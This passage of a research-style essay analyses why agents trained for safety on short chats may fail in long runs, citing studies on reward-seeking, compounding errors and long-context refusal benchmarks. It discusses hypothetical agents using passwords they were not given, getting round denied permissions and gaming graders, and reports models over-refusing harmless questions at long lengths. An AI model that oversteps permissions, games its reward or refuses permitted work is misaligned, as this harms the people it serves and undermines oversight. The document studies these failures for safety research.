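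Some evidence suggests that long contexts can cause trouble even in models built to accept them. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents on tasks with added padding. Some models that accept at least a million tokens lost more than half their performance at 100,000. The paper suggests this may be because training focused on short sequences, which would make long tasks out-of-distribution. With more padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful tasks more often and Grok 4 Fast refused them less often. This mixed result fits the explanation, which gives a reason to expect unpredictable behaviour but not a change in a particular direction. However, these are older models, and because capability also fell on harmless tasks, the results don't isolate a failure of safety training.

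In an agent run, Q also depends on the agent's own behaviour, because each action affects what the agent reads next. An early mistake can lead to a history even less like the training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Theorems about such compounding errors come from reinforcement learning and robotics.

### Different rules that fit the same examples

Suppose every safety example is shorter than 4,000 tokens. A model could learn rule A, "refuse harmful requests", or rule B, "refuse harmful requests in the first 4,000 tokens of a chat". Both rules produce the same reply to every example, so the training loss can't favour either. In terms of probabilities, with D for the data,

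Pr(A | D) / Pr(B | D) = Pr(A) / Pr(B)

Training data can fit several rules that disagree about new cases, a problem called underdetermination. If two rules produce the same behaviour in every episode under 4,000 tokens, training on those episodes can't favour one over the other, even if the rules differ in longer episodes. The odds of the model learning one rule rather than the other then depend only on what it tended to learn in the first place, and adding a million more short examples would not change them.

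Researchers have seen this happen in simpler systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have told the two strategies apart from the training scores, because both collected the coin every time.

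Rule B is probably not the most worrying mistake. Learning methods tend to favour simpler rules, and rule B needs everything in rule A plus a way to count tokens, which brings no benefit in training. Pretraining also exposes a language model to text about harm in many settings, which makes rule A easier to learn.

A more plausible mistake is learning a simplified rule. In most refusal examples, the danger is in the user's latest message, so "refuse if the latest message asks for something harmful" fits the data as well as rule A does. It is also simpler, because the model can ignore the rest of the history. This rule would work at any length if the danger appears in a direct request, but it would fail in the billing run even at step 3. K2-Horizon's models seem to have learned a similar rule, since they reacted more to risky words than to risky meanings. Other limited rules are possible, such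 as a refusal habit that controls only the first few words of a reply, after which pretraining habits take over.

Length is therefore only one of several features that much of the short data shares, along with a lack of tool results and a conversation that has only just begun. To rule out a limited rule, a developer needs examples in which that rule gives the wrong answer. One long example in which the model should refuse is inconsistent with rule B, though training would need more than one to have much effect. A short example with a password in a tool result is likewise inconsistent with the rule about the latest message. On this argument, developers might need only a modest number of well-chosen long examples, rather than having to make all their safety data long.

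### Long training for capability, short training for safety

Capability training, unlike the causes discussed so far, might give an agent a reason to behave badly late in a run. Developers train agents on long tasks and reward them for success, while much of the safety training, as with Anthropic's Claude 4, has consisted of chat. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, lists reinforcement learning on longer-horizon tasks among the trends whose effects on model behaviour the organization wants to understand.

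A simple equation shows how this difference could matter. Suppose that a fraction p of an agent's attempts at a task show some trait, such as using any password it finds. Let r₁ be the average reward for attempts with the trait and r₀ the average for those without it. In the simplest models of selection, training changes p in proportion to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

This is the covariance between the trait and the reward, which measures how strongly they go together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to traits that become more common even though the reward doesn't target them. It uses an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology.

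Suppose the billing agent uses a stray password in 10% of its training runs. It finishes the task in 70% of those runs and in 60% of the others. If the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, the expression equals 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. This is positive, so training makes the agent use stray passwords more often, even though no one meant to reward that.

Short refusal examples don't directly reduce the habit. A chat without tools offers no passwords to use, so p is zero, which makes the whole expression zero. Refusal training can reduce the habit only if it transfers, for example because the model learns a general respect for other people's property. Such transfer is plausible, but it has to outweigh the direct effect of the long tasks.

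Training on many different tasks may encourage reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common in reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and reward-seeking is one such strategy.

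An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests one reason. In the model, an agent can solve each task either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about how the grader will score it. A specific skill may be of little use on other tasks, while practice at reasoning about graders can help in every environment that has one. If this reasoning also gives the agent an early advantage and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do, it outcompetes them once there are enough environments. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments this takes. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that improving at one approach to a task doesn't help with the other.

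Reward-seeking could explain why a model passes short safety tests and then misbehaves in long tasks, since safe replies score well in the tests while finishing scores well in the tasks. This is an inference, and the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues concerns the variety of training, not its length. Varied training should also favour good strategies that are useful in most environments, such as reading instructions carefully and checking results.

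The evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader favoured. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and found no such effect. The difference may come from the models or from their training. Neither experiment tested whether reward-seeking gets stronger late in a long agent run.

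Developers can also narrow the gap between the two kinds of training, as NVIDIA did to some extent by training agents to ignore instructions hidden in documents. In the password example, a grader could give zero to any run in which it detects the agent using the password. If it detects a fraction c of the runs in which the agent does so, the average reward for those runs falls to 0.7 × (1 − c). This is below 0.6 when c exceeds one seventh, so a grader that misses most violations could still make the habit less common. But the violations it misses would still be rewarded, and training might favour the ones that are hardest to detect.

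## What happens in reinforcement learning and robotics when training is shorter than deployment?

Robotics researchers encountered compounding errors long before language-model agents existed, because a robot's training runs are usually shorter and tidier than its deployment. They have generally found that performance falls over a long deployment, at a rate that depends largely on whether the learner has practised recovering from its own mistakes. Under certain conditions, training on short tasks is enough for long ones.

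### How one mistake leads to the next

Imitation learning trains a system to copy a teacher. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer records the teacher's action in each situation, then trains the system to predict the action from the situation. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model works the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

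Suppose the teacher is a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings contain no examples of a car near the verge, so a learner that drifts there after a small steering error has never seen how to steer back. Its next action is close to a guess and may take it further off course.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner chooses wrongly at a share ε of the steps in the teacher's own runs. Over T steps, the learner's expected total cost can exceed the teacher's by at most

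εT²

One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, so it leaves the teacher's path in at most a fraction εT of runs. The other arises because the learner may then incur the full penalty of 1 at every remaining step.

If the error rate ε is 1% and the teacher's own cost is zero, the bound over 10 steps is 1, and the maximum possible cost is 10. Over 500 steps the bound is 2,500, but the maximum possible cost is 500. The bound exceeds the maximum whenever ε is larger than 1/T, where T is the number of steps. For 500 steps, that threshold is 0.2%.

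The real cost can still be very high. If the learner has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and never recovers from it, the expected cost is

T − Σ (1 − ε)ᵗ

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. A learner that recovers at once from every mistake pays only εT.

| | 10 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible cost | 10 | 500 |
| Ross and Bagnell's bound, εT² | 1 | 2,500 |
| Expected cost with no recovery | 0.53 | 402 |
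| Expected cost with immediate recovery, εT | 0.1 | 5 |

The learner that never recovers spends about 5% of the short run in trouble, but 80% of the long one.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), starts with ordinary cloning. The learner then acts for itself, and the teacher labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. The developer adds these labelled situations to the data, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats. After a few rounds, the data includes examples of cars near the verge and the steering that brings them back.

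The learner's extra cost is then at most about uεT, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always repair the damage in a step or two, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T.

One test used a kart-racing game. A learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it saw, because the laps were so alike. A learner trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

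However, some mistakes can't be repaired. If even the teacher can't limit the damage, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². In the billing example, an agent can restore a broken configuration file but can't take back a password it has posted publicly. DAgger can make such errors rarer, but it doesn't reduce the harm each one causes.

Parts of language-model training already resemble DAgger. NVIDIA's teacher models give feedback on text the learner produced, but mostly on single turns rather than on a chain of the learner's own turns. For safety, the 76 training moments in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* are closer to DAgger because they come from agent runs. The obvious obstacle to doing this at scale is the teacher's time, since a driver can label a road scene at a glance, but a person labelling step 240 of the billing run may first have to read 400,000 tokens.

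### When plain cloning is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the horizon penalty for cloning can be much smaller than εT², and sometimes absent, if the learner trains on complete runs with the usual log-probability loss. For years, the εT² result had made cloning seem a poor choice for long tasks.

Their analysis counts whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the teacher somewhere in 5% of runs. After a few hundred complete demonstrations, at least one of them has almost certainly exposed the difference, whether the runs are 10 steps long or 500. When the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner's extra cost is, apart from constant factors, at most

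R ln|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total cost of a run, |Π| is the number of policies that the learner could end up with, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations, ln|Π|/n is about 0.0014. If each step can cost up to 1, so that R equals T, the result is 0.014 for 10 steps and 0.69 for 500. The cost grows 50-fold, in line with the length of the run, and not 2,500-fold as in the older bound. If the total cost can't exceed 1 however long the run is, length adds nothing.

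This favourable result for cloning depends on two conditions. The learner must be able to represent the teacher's policy, and it must use the same policy at every step, because a separate rule for each step would make ln|Π| grow with T. Language models meet the second condition, since the same parameters produce every token.

The most important condition here is that the demonstrations are as long as the deployment. If they all stop after 10 steps, none of them can reveal that a policy copies the teacher perfectly until step 10 and goes wrong at step 11. Ross and Bagnell make the same assumption, so even their pessimistic bound describes a learner that has seen the teacher act for all T steps. Short safety examples don't meet this condition, so neither theorem applies to them. Foster and colleagues therefore show that errors need not compound quadratically, but their result doesn't address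 safety training that covers only the beginning of a run.

### Discounts and artificial endings

Reinforcement learning has no teacher to copy. The learner tries actions and receives rewards, and developers often count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps away has the weight γᵏ. All the weights together add up to

1 / (1 − γ)

which is called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but very little: at γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.7%.

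The choice of γ can reverse a decision. Suppose the billing agent at step 240 can use the password and earn a reward of 1 for finishing 60 steps later, but this leads to a penalty of 10 after 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.55 and the discounted penalty is 0.07, so the agent does better by using the password. At γ = 0.999, they are 0.94 and 6.1, so the penalty outweighs the reward.

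Many language-model agents train without a discount, for example with GRPO in its usual form. The end of the episode then acts as the horizon. If the billing run ends at step 300, a penalty due at step 740 has no effect on training at any value of γ.

Episodes often end only because the developer set a time limit. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) examined what happens when training treats such a cutoff as a true ending. Imagine a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step for a job that never ends, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Continuing is always worth 100. If training episodes stop after 100 steps and the learner counts no reward after that, continuing seems to be worth 63 at the start of an episode and only 1 at the last step. A robot that can't tell how much time is left averages the values over all 100 steps, which gives about 37.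 It would then accept a shortcut that gives a reward of 50 at once but prevents any further reward.

The correction depends on why the limit exists. If the real job continues past the cutoff, the learner should add an estimate of what the future is worth:

target at a time limit = r + γV(s′)

target at a true ending = r

where r is the latest reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the situation that follows. If the limit really is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues instead let the agent observe the remaining time. This can change its behaviour near the end: their simulated hopping robot learned to leap forward just before the clock ran out, since a fall after that cost nothing.

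Developers training language models face a similar choice when a run reaches its token limit. Scoring every unfinished run as a failure may teach the agent to hurry. NVIDIA avoids this by ignoring unfinished coding runs, but the agent then learns nothing from its longest runs.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* adapted a common robot-control algorithm to learn without artificial episode endings. After simple changes to the rewards, the new version did as well as the episodic one or better, and depended less on the choice of γ. But it ran into failures when the robot's body no longer returned to a starting position between attempts. A reset marks the end of an episode, but it also gets the learner out of situations it can't yet handle.

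### Reaching farther than in training

A policy trained on short tasks can sometimes succeed at longer ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that receive a goal, such as a place in a maze. They connect success at distant goals with a property called planning invariance, which means that a policy heading for a distant goal takes the same action as it would if its goal were a waypoint on the route.

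Suppose such a policy can reach any goal within 10 steps. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint 10 steps away, and the policy already acts correctly towards that waypoint. It can therefore reach goals at 20 steps, and by the same argument at 40, 80 and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that policies with this property can exist under certain assumptions. One is that distance is defined so that going through a waypoint is never shorter than the best direct route.

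The argument works only if each waypoint includes everything that matters later. For a robot with a limited battery, the best way to reach the next door depends on how far it has to go afterwards, so the waypoint must include the charge, as in "at the door with 80% charge left". Likewise, the information available to an agent at step 240 would need to include the permissions it received at step 1. If a summary has dropped them, good behaviour over short stretches won't add up to good behaviour over the whole run.

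The doubling argument also assumes that the policy is perfect over short distances. A policy that completes each 10-step leg 95% of the time, with independent failures, would complete fifty legs in a row only about 8% of the time.

Experiments with robot arms suggest that longer training helps in practice. *CRONOS* (2026) tested robot policies on four manipulation tasks in a row without stopping. It compared ordinary episodic training, with a horizon of 80 steps, with training that continued for 320 steps. The two did about equally well on the first task. On the second, a policy based on the model OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after the longer training and 26% after the shorter, while one based on SpatialVLA succeeded 33% and 18% of the time. By the fourth task, the longer training had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and nearly tripled SpatialVLA's.

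A test of the first task alone would have missed almost all of this difference. The advantage also appeared on sequences of tasks that the policies had never practised, so they had learned more than a fixed routine. However, the longer training gave the policies both longer runs and practice at starting a task from wherever the previous one had left the objects, and that practice may have mattered more than the length of the runs.

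### How much of a long run should an agent imitate?

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied the length of the training examples for language-model agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate a stronger model's work in a command-line terminal. Every version used the same set of about 59,000 trajectories, cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens depending on the version. Each version then attempted every task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench eight times.

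| Training cutoff | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times in eight | Successes after an error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 | 4 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 8 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 9 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 | 9 | 83 | 51 hours |

The agents with the shortest training gave up too early. In one task with a faulty web-scraping program, the 4,000-token model never recovered after seeing the bug. It dismissed the bug as acceptable, edited a later report instead of the corrupted data, or spent its remaining effort on an unrelated error. The theory of cloning would predict this, because a teacher's responses to failure mostly come later in a run and a short cutoff removes many of them.

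Longer training taught the agents to diagnose an error and try again. In one task, they had to repair an old Fortran build, which they could do only after the build had failed. They succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts with the shortest training and 7 of 8 with the longest.

At 16,000 tokens, persistence began to cause new problems. On the web-scraping task, an agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. The 8,000-token model solved this task in all eight attempts, while the 16,000-token model solved it in five.

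The average length of successful runs rose from 10.8 steps at the 12,000-token cutoff to 12.7 at 16,000, which Dang and colleagues take as a sign of too much persistence. But part of that rise may come from solving harder tasks that need more steps. Comparing models on the same easy task, repairing a version conflict in a software library, is cleaner. The model with full 16,000-token training solved it every time, averaging 17.5 steps. A version trained on complete short openings and then on only half of the long continuations also solved it every time, but averaged 9.9 steps.

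To explain why longer imitation stops helping, Dang and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a model imitates over the full run when it has trained only on the first H decisions. In simplified form, the extra loss is at most

B(H) + c √((C(H) + ln(2/δ)) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. B(H) is the damage that can come from never seeing the rest of the run. C(H) measures how complex the behaviour to be learned is, N is the number of trajectories, and c collects the constants. As H grows, B(H) shrinks but C(H) rises, because histories become more varied later in a run. The best cutoff can therefore lie somewhere in the middle when the data is limited.

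The theorem concerns how well the model imitates, not whether it finishes tasks, and it doesn't account for the excess persistence. It also assumes that c is finite, meaning that getting better at the start of a run limits the errors in the rest. Whether this holds for safety training on short examples is close to the point in dispute.

Dang and colleagues recommend training first on short openings and then on the long continuations to which the model already assigns the highest probability. Using the most probable three quarters of the long continuations raised the number of successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. Using all of them raised it to 123, and using a random half raised it to 121. Most of the improvement at that length therefore comes from training on short openings first, rather than from selecting the continuations. Extra passes through the data may also account for some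 of it.

If safety training works similarly, developers could keep their short examples and add a moderate number of long ones at the end. That is an extrapolation from a small model and modest lengths. The longest cutoff here is about 4% of the billing agent's 400,000 tokens, and most successful runs took fewer than 20 steps.

### Agents that never start afresh

Most benchmarks give an agent a clean environment for each task, while a deployed agent may keep its conversation, files and notes from one task to the next. In *No Reset* (2026), Froger and colleagues adapted GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, to test this difference. In *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, Voss (2026) reports that agents that scored well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as context, files and earlier errors accumulated.

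*HandsOffBench* (2026) shows a similar gap on a harder test. It consists of 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of web applications and online services, and a single project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model, using an agent harness, fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no model completed a whole project. Under identical scoring, agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a complete project than on the same subtasks in isolation. Some of this drop probably comes from errors in the earlier decisions and files that later subtasks depend on, and some from the long history itself.

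There is good evidence that the content of an agent's history can matter more than its length. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could rarely solve without experience from an earlier, similar task. They succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases when that experience was still valid, whether the conversation held one, three or ten earlier tasks. When the experience was out of date, their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten, as each additional outdated example made them more likely to repeat an old habit.

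This matters for safety if permissions change. An agent that has deleted temporary files ten times with the user's approval might do it again after the user withdraws that approval. The experiment didn't test this case, but the two have the same structure.

Agents may also check their work less as a task goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many user requests, agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on. They relied increasingly on code and results from earlier turns, which could leave early errors in place. Fewer steps could also mean the agents were working more efficiently, since an agent doesn't need to load the same data twice.

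The benchmark also tested resetting the environment once during a task. This helped where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern would appear even if resets had no effect, because the comparison sorted tasks by their scores without a reset, and tasks that scored unusually low by chance would tend to do better on any second attempt.

Running without resets can also help agents. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran five agents on the same research tasks with and without resets. All five found good solutions sooner, on average, when they kept their earlier work, and several benefited more on later tasks. The benefit varied widely between agents and types of task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained enough to nearly catch up with stronger models.

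A run without resets therefore helps an agent that has built up useful work and hurts one that has built up errors. To study the errors separately, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 flawed states that earlier agents had left after declaring their work complete. A new agent receives the original request and the flawed files, but not the earlier agent's history or any warning. This separates the effect of inherited errors from that of a long context, much as DAgger separates a car's position near the verge from the drive that took it there. A safety version could give a new agent a project in which someone has already copied an administrator's password into a script.

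Training can also connect one task to the next. Voss describes Seq-RL, a method from Froger and colleagues, as reinforcement learning over sequences of tasks, which teaches the agent how its earlier actions limit later ones. The benefits carried over to types of task that weren't in training. Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a related approach in which the model alternates between solving tasks and updating its notes about the environment, with reinforcement learning across the whole sequence. Both methods train for better results on later tasks, so an agent could learn to keep careful notes about permissions only if ignoring a permission lowers its score.

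### From finishing tasks to acting safely

All these results measure task performance, but some of the mathematics applies directly to safety because the theorems don't depend on what the cost represents. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, Ross and Bagnell's bound limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The central mechanism also applies to safety. An agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so it needs training in the situations its own mistakes produce.

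For many harms, the important question is whether a violation happens at all during a run. A cost that measures only this is at most 1 however long the run is, so the bound is εT instead of εT². Risk accumulates with each step, but there is no extra factor for the time that follows a mistake. The guarantee is still weak, since an ε of 1% makes the bound greater than 1 after 100 steps.

Stopping makes a larger difference. A software agent can often halt and ask for help, whereas a driver near the verge has to keep steering. The learner that never recovers has an expected cost of 402 over 500 steps. If it had a 10% chance at each step after its first mistake of noticing the trouble and stopping, its expected cost would fall below 10, even though it would be no better at avoiding mistakes. However, nearly all of its runs would end unfinished, so it would score close to zero on a benchmark that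 counts only completed tasks.

Needless stops also prevent more tasks from being finished when runs are long. An agent that wrongly halts at 1% of steps finishes 90% of 10-step tasks, but fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. Training on long tasks therefore discourages stopping much more strongly than training on short ones. Unless the grader can tell necessary stops from needless ones, this pressure may reduce both.

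Stopping isn't always safe either. In the position paper *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, which reports no experiments, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that a car that repeatedly waits too cautiously can cause a deadlock or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour. The billing agent has a similar problem if it stops halfway through moving the database and leaves customers' records split between two versions. A refusal in a chat rarely has such consequences, because nothing has happened yet. Late in a run, an agent may need to restore a backup and report the problem before it can safely stop, which takes several correct steps in a row.

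The habit of recovering from errors can conflict with safety. When Dang and colleagues counted successes after an error, their list of errors included denied permissions along with missing files and failed commands. That makes sense in a terminal benchmark, where a denied permission often comes from a wrong file setting that the agent should fix. But the error in the billing run is a real limit on what the agent may do, and an agent that has learned to treat every error as an obstacle will look for a way around it. A developer could teach the difference with long runs in which asking for access scores higher than finding the password.

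## Does a model still refuse the same harmful request when more text surrounds it?

The number of tokens is the easiest to test alone of the four differences between the billing run and the lock example. An experimenter can pad one harmful request with other text and count how often the model still refuses. Refusals fall sharply in some models, rise in others, and hardly change in several newer ones. These results differ partly because experimenters count different things as refusals.

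### Four agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya and colleagues ran this test on agents in December 2025. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and openly harmful tasks, with harmless tasks for comparison. In a typical harmful task, the agent is asked to generate a video of two invented politicians talking and post it as genuine.

The team tested GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast with padding of 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, and 800,000 in one case. The padding was random tokens, passages of fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages on related topics, or other tasks that the prompt told the agent to ignore. When the padding came before the task, the request was still the last thing the model read. When it came after, the request could be 200,000 tokens before the start of the model's reply, so the test measures the effect of distance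 as well as length.

GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks with little padding and about 40% with a lot. Its refusal rate for fraud and other illegal activities started to rise at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than for other kinds of harm. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% across all lengths, and GPT-5's stayed high.

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell instead, but it is unclear by how much. The abstract reports a drop from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the body reports that refusals halved, which would leave about 40%. The two statements may refer to different lengths or positions of padding. The fall is large either way, but the 10% figure, which people are likely to quote, is less certain.

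The set-up makes it hard to compare the models. GPT-5 often offers a harmless alternative instead of plainly declining, and the model that judged refusals for the others didn't count many of these replies as refusals, so the team used a different judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5. GPT-5 also couldn't handle 200,000 tokens of padding, so its tests stopped at 150,000. The team reached three of the four models through an outside provider, and some refusals may have come from a provider's filter instead of the model. Such filters can also have problems with long inputs, which *LongGuard* (2026) tries to fix.

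When the padding is made of other tasks, some of those tasks are harmful too, so an agent that refuses may be reacting to the padding and not to its own task. Random tokens and fiction avoid this problem, but a model in deployment almost never reads anything like a long stream of random tokens.

### Refusals after the work has begun

Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal delayed if the agent uses at least one tool before refusing. They suggest that delays occur because many tools and subtasks have both good and bad uses. For instance, an agent might run a search for a disinformation task and refuse only when it has to publish the result.

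As the random padding after the task grew longer, delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues take this as a sign that long contexts may weaken early detection of harm, so the agent notices the problem only after starting the task.

However, delayed refusals can become a larger share of all refusals even as their number falls. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 tasks, 70 immediately and 10 after a delay. With padding, it refuses only 10, 5 immediately and 5 after a delay. The delayed share has risen from 12.5% to 50% because immediate refusals fell more sharply than delayed ones, not because the agent is putting off its refusals.

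A delay in refusing matters more when the agent's first steps can't be undone. AgentHarm's scoring partly accounts for this, because a run that ends in refusal can still earn partial credit for the harmful steps completed before it. A refusal rate alone doesn't show those steps.

A late refusal can also be correct. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, distinguishes reasons to stop that exist before the agent starts from reasons that appear during the work. It also distinguishes tasks that only produce information from those with irreversible effects. AgentHarm's tasks are harmful from the first line, so an agent that refuses late has missed a reason to stop that was already there. In the billing run, however, the reason to stop first appears at step 240.

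*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) proposes a training method in which agents practise refusing in the middle of a task as well as at the beginning. At each step the agent can call a tool, give a final answer or choose a refusal action, which ends the run and records a reason. The method trains all three choices together.

### Harmful requests inside long documents

The LongSafety benchmark (Lu et al., February 2025) is an earlier and larger test that used ordinary question-and-answer models without tools. Its 1,543 cases average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens. Most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses less than 55% of the time.

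The benchmark also compares short and long versions of the same cases. Models that did well on the short versions didn't always do well on the long ones, and both longer inputs and text related to the request tended to make responses less safe. So the ranking of models on a short safety test may change with even a modest increase in length, since the average case is less than 2% as long as the billing agent's 400,000 tokens.

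The 55% figure is weak evidence about current models because all 16 models are at least two generations old. Hong and colleagues used the benchmark in 2026, but they tested detectors rather than the models that write the replies.

In the more recent *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues mainly study a kind of attack, but their control condition is a clean test of length. They took 100 blunt harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and presented each one word for word, either with no surrounding text or inside a text of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. The user's question was neutral and only asked the model to synthesize the information provided.

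| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Average of all 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |

At 64,000 tokens, 11 of the 15 models still gave safe responses at least 96% of the time, and the average share of safe responses would be 97% without Gemini 3 Flash. So for most of these models, adding 64,000 tokens had little effect on whether they refused a plainly worded request. This would be expected if refusal depends on features of the request that don't change with its position. Gemini 3 Flash is a large exception, and it is newer than several of the models that stayed safe, so newer models don't necessarily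 avoid the problem.

The test is easy in some respects. Every model scored 100% at the start, which suggests that the requests were too blatant to distinguish careful models from barely careful ones. A model could become much less inclined to refuse and still refuse every time. With 100 requests, a perfect score is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Fu and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if a judge gives it the top mark of 5 for fulfilling the request, so an answer that partly fulfils a harmful request counts as safe.

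### Why a refusal rate is not a safety rate

A model that answers fewer questions of every kind will also answer fewer harmful ones. Refusals of harmless questions can help show whether this happens in long contexts.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, built a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave models slices of it from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long. Some questions contained a false premise. One stated that a certain star was 500 thousand kilometres wide and asked if that was right, when the text gave 412 thousand. The model should correct the number, but it could also wrongly agree or decline to answer.

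Models hardly ever agreed with the false number, at any length. What rose was the share of questions they declined to answer.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
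| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | not tested | not tested |

The rise in refusals isn't perfectly smooth, and the questions differed from one length to the next. But Eliav also asked the same 20 questions at every length, and refusals rose on those too.

These refusals have nothing to do with harm, and they don't seem to come only from failing to find the answer. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered at least 98% of plain factual questions about the same text but declined to answer 70% of the questions with a false premise. Eliav suggests that training, which penalizes confident mistakes, may have taught models to abstain when unsure, but didn't test this.

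Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of the models with a perfect record in the test by Fu and colleagues, where it was safe on 100% of harmful requests at 64,000 tokens. In the other experiment, it declined most of a set of harmless questions at the same length, so we can't conclude from the perfect record alone that it recognized the harm every time. But the tasks are very different, and Fu and colleagues found that models could usually piece together harmless requests scattered through a text, so general confusion is unlikely to explain all of the models' refusals.

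The same doubt applies to GPT-4.1-nano in the AgentHarm test. If its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 5% to 40% while its refusals of harmless ones rose just as much, it became less useful but no better at telling the two apart. The difference between the two rates is the useful measure. Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks.

Falling refusals can mislead in the opposite direction. If r is the share of harmful tasks that an agent refuses at the outset, and s is its chance of completing a task that it doesn't refuse, the share of harmful tasks it completes is

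(1 − r) × s

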